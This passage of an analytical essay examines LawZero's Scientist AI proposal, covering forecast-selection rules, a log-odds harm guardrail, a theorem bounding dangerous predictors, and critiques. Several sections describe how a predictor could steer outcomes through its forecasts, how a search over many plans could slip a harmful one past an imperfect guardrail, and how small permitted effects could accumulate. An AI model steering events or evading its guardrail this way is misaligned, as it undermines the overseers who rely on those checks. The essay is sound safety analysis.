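LawZero's researchers have suggested two different rules for choosing a forecast. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues proposed choosing without regard to consequences, such as by picking the forecast that commits least about the future. In July, Bengio and colleagues allowed the scaffold to prefer the forecast with the lowest predicted harm, provided that the rule is explicit and people audit it. For the bank run, the first rule would select the 60% forecast and the second the 10% forecast, so the choice of rule changes the chance of a run by 50 percentage points.

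In an April 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio described an election in which voters trust an AI so much that whichever candidate it names will win. To apply the harm rule there, someone would have to decide which candidate's victory would do less harm. The other rule might not settle the choice either. If the two self-fulfilling forecasts were 20% and 80%, they would be equally committal, and the scaffold would need a coin toss or another rule.

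Sometimes no announcement satisfies the equation. Bengio and colleagues say the scaffold can then publish the one that comes closest. In Hudson's intensive-care example, where a forecast risk of death above 70% triggers extra care, the closest announcement is 70%. It is wrong by 20 percentage points, while any higher number would be wrong by more than 50. Since 70% is not above the threshold, the patient would go without the extra care, just as with the searching predictor. A predictor using a rule based on harm would announce a number above 70%, which would be less accurate but would probably save the patient.

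### A guardrail that can only choose silence

Before publishing an answer, the scaffold uses the same network to estimate the probability of a harm that the designers have specified, both if the system publishes the answer and if it publishes nothing. The scaffold compares the two probabilities as log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). This *guardrail* withholds the answer if publishing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a chosen threshold, α.

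Suppose the harm is a bank run, which has a 20% chance if the newspaper prints nothing, and α is 1.

| Candidate forecast | Chance of a run if published | Rise in log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | None | Publish |
| 60% | 60% | 1.79 | Stay silent |
| 90% | 90% | 3.58 | Stay silent |

If the network's estimates are right, this threshold prevents any single announcement from raising the chance of a run above about 40%. A threshold of 0.1 would lower that limit to about 22%. The newspaper that searched for the best accuracy score raised the chance to 94.6%.

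The guardrail performs a small search by simulating the effects of its two possible outputs, the answer and silence, before choosing one. In the interview, Bengio called this decision "an agentic choice" whose only goal is to avoid dangerous actions. By Byrnes's criterion, the complete system is therefore a goal-seeker, even if the network inside it is not. Unlike with an ordinary searching predictor, people have written down the goal and can change it.

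The guardrail also has far fewer ways to influence what happens, because it chooses between only two outputs. That choice carries at most one bit of information, while a forecast in whole percentages can carry almost seven bits, and a hundred words chosen freely from a vocabulary of a thousand can carry about 1,000. The guardrail can't write a manipulative message, though it may fail to stop one.

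But the predictor's permitted effects can add up. Suppose a harm has a 1% chance and each answer raises its log-odds by just under 0.1. One answer raises the chance to only 1.1%, but if the effects add, 50 answers raise it to about 60%. Bengio and colleagues say that developers must check the risk of the whole deployment separately, and suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among the answers.

Silence can also influence people. If a newspaper prints a forecast every morning and one day leaves the space blank, depositors may guess why. The design relies on silence being the cautious option, which would be false in that case.

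### Are dangerous predictors rare?

In Theorem 5.26, Bengio and colleagues try to bound the chance that training produces a network that gives false answers to the guardrail's questions. They call a predictor dangerous if publishing its guarded answers would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. The posterior, not the predictor, determines the size of that rise.

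They then group predictors into bands with similar values of the penalty J. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. Let C be the largest factor by which training multiplies the share in any band. At every step of training,

chance that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R

If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. The proof just adds up the bands, so how informative the theorem is depends on the values of C and R, which nobody can calculate directly.

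The case for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail would have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of 100 users to cause serious harm. If 1% of the predictors in a band made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

They present this calculation as an illustration, and its weak point is the assumption that errors are independent. A network that wrongly classifies flattery as harmless might make all 10,000 errors for that one reason. If 1% of predictors make that mistake and it causes every error, 1% of predictors will still make all 10,000 errors.

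An appendix gives a geometric version of the argument. If a predictor's errors point in a random direction across a million questions, of which 10,000 matter for the harm, those 10,000 account for 1% of the total squared error on average, and the chance that they account for 2% or more is at most about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰. But training doesn't spread errors at random. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the argument can fail if the penalty J barely detects the harmful errors.

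#### Would training favour them?

Even if dangerous predictors start out rare, training might make them common. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the model that best predicts the data will probably be a consequentialist, a system that makes choices based on their expected results, because such systems solve a wide range of problems. A commenter replied that developers make predictors by fitting models to past observations, not by trapping an agent in a box and asking it for forecasts.

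In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that agentic predictors fill an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors. That supports a small R, but the objection is about C. If goal-directed reasoning makes a network better at prediction, training could select for it without rewarding its effects on the world. Bengio and colleagues answer that a dangerous predictor would also need its errors to line up with a particular harm, and that nothing in training favours that pattern. This answer is plausible for a goal unrelated to prediction, but less reassuring for the accidental routes to search described earlier, which start from habits that help with prediction.

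Researchers could test the claim that R is small by training many networks and looking for dangerous ones with similar penalties. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none wouldn't prove it, because the search might have missed them.

#### Harms outside the theorem

The safety argument concerns harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause. One false forecast can cause a bank run, so the theorem gives a newspaper little protection. In that case, safety depends on the accuracy of the network and the guardrail.

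Bengio and colleagues also exclude:

- deliberate misuse
- honest mistakes from too little data or computation
- hazards that the data don't reveal
- a prior or dataset that someone has rigged
- agents built around the predictor
- several predictors that influence one another

They only partly address the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), which is getting a network to report what it internally represents. They can ask the network about anything expressible in words, but it may hold other information that never appears in its answers.

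A commenter on *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, a 2025 paper about Scientist AI, liked the direction but saw no real assurance of safety and no fundamental advantage. A more modest defence, offered in reply, was that training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent when it rewards outcomes in the world, measures them over long periods and gives the system frequent feedback. Scientist AI avoids rewarding such outcomes, so on this view there is a reason to prefer it even if the theorem's bound is too loose to be useful.

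### Putting the search back

A developer can turn the disinterested predictor into a searching predictor with a few lines of code that query the network for Q(event | do(announce p)) at each candidate p and publish the candidate with the best expected score. The search uses the ability that the design trains, and a more accurate network would make it more effective. Bengio and colleagues require people to audit the scaffold's rules, but "publish the forecast with the best expected accuracy" sounds harmless, so an auditor would have to know why it rewards steering to see the problem.

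A user could also ask for a plan instead of a forecast. The critique *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* gives the example of a user asking how to cure cancer. The system might answer with steps that include building an AI agent to do it. The guardrail should withhold that answer if it predicts that following the steps would cause the specified harm. This works only if the network can foresee how people would carry out the plan and the designers have specified the right harm.

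In the interview, Bengio agreed that people could use the predictor to choose actions, and said that LawZero intends to do so. The system would estimate the probability that each action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal. But searching over many actions would make it more likely that a harmful one gets past the guardrail. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one in a thousand harmful plans. If its errors are independent, a search through 1,000 harmful plans has a 63% chance of finding at least one that passes.

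Bengio called it hopeless to defend an imperfect guardrail against a system trained to defeat it. His solution is to use one network as both the system and the guardrail, and train it not to pursue actions where the guardrail's estimates are uncertain. The network would also output a confidence level for each estimate, so that the guardrail could reject doubtful cases. Engineers use a similar pessimism in robot planning. This approach could reduce mistakes, but it wouldn't stop a developer from giving an accurate predictor a bad goal.

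### Learning from published forecasts

Each training run uses a fixed dataset, so events after publication can't affect that run. But Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add those events to the data for the next run. Over several runs, the network would learn from the results of its own past forecasts, much as it would in ordinary retraining.

The labels should help the network interpret those results. If the data record both that the newspaper announced 30% and that the bank later failed, the network can treat the forecast as a possible cause of the failure. It will learn much less about the effects of forecasts that nobody has made. If the newspaper has announced about 10% for years, the data contain almost no information about how depositors would respond to 60%, and the scaffold needs that information to find all the fixed points.

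People can also start rewarding steering again when they choose between runs. Bengio and colleagues forbid developers from selecting future predictors based on deployment results, but publishers usually judge forecasters by their track records. A publisher could instead compare designs using answers that were kept hidden, as with a counterfactual oracle.

It may also be hard to keep the runs separate. Bengio hopes to borrow methods of *continual learning*, in which a system keeps absorbing new information while people use it. With frequent updates, it might no longer be clear where one dataset ends and the next begins.

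### Would a searching system be more useful?

Someone who only wants an accurate forecast gains nothing from a predictor that gives up accuracy for a better score. But people often want to influence events. A bank regulator would like to know which announcement would calm depositors, and a company would rather have software that completes a task than software that forecasts whether the task will succeed.

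Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, wrote that the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI had been that "the world wants agents", and Scientist AI wasn't one. LawZero plans to build an agent partly in response to this objection. In the meantime, Bengio wants companies to use the predictor to check their existing agents' actions. He agreed that building a second model of equal ability would roughly double the computing cost, but he thinks a guardrail could be smaller because it specialises in predicting harm.

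Another worry is that a system that can't run experiments will learn less than one that can. Bengio replied that a good predictor can estimate how much each experiment would reveal, and the scaffold can then choose informative experiments that the guardrail rates as safe. The scaffold would again be choosing actions by their predicted effects, with knowledge as the goal.

Bengio expects Scientist AI to be at least as capable as current systems, because it reasons in explicit steps and learns causes that still hold when circumstances change. Wiblin doubted this, arguing that companies would already be investing in the approach if it were true. Bengio answered that he hadn't yet published the mathematics and that competition left companies little attention for a different method.

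LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement released with the safety argument in July, claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The theorem doesn't establish that there is no trade-off between usefulness and safety, because it doesn't compare the predictor's abilities with those of a system that searches. The July paper proposes tests of its assumptions but reports no experiments.

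In April, Bengio described two kinds of prototype. LawZero would train small models from scratch, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It would also retrain larger existing models on the labelled data, which is cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantee. He had no guardrail results to report, but early experiments had shown that capability was hard to measure. Most of the open models LawZero tried did worse on standard tests after a little further training on any data, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those tests. A drop in a prototype's scores might therefore not be caused by the new method.

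Wiblin also reports that critics worry Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists by April and was negotiating with governments for more. Bengio estimated that a full-scale model would cost billions.
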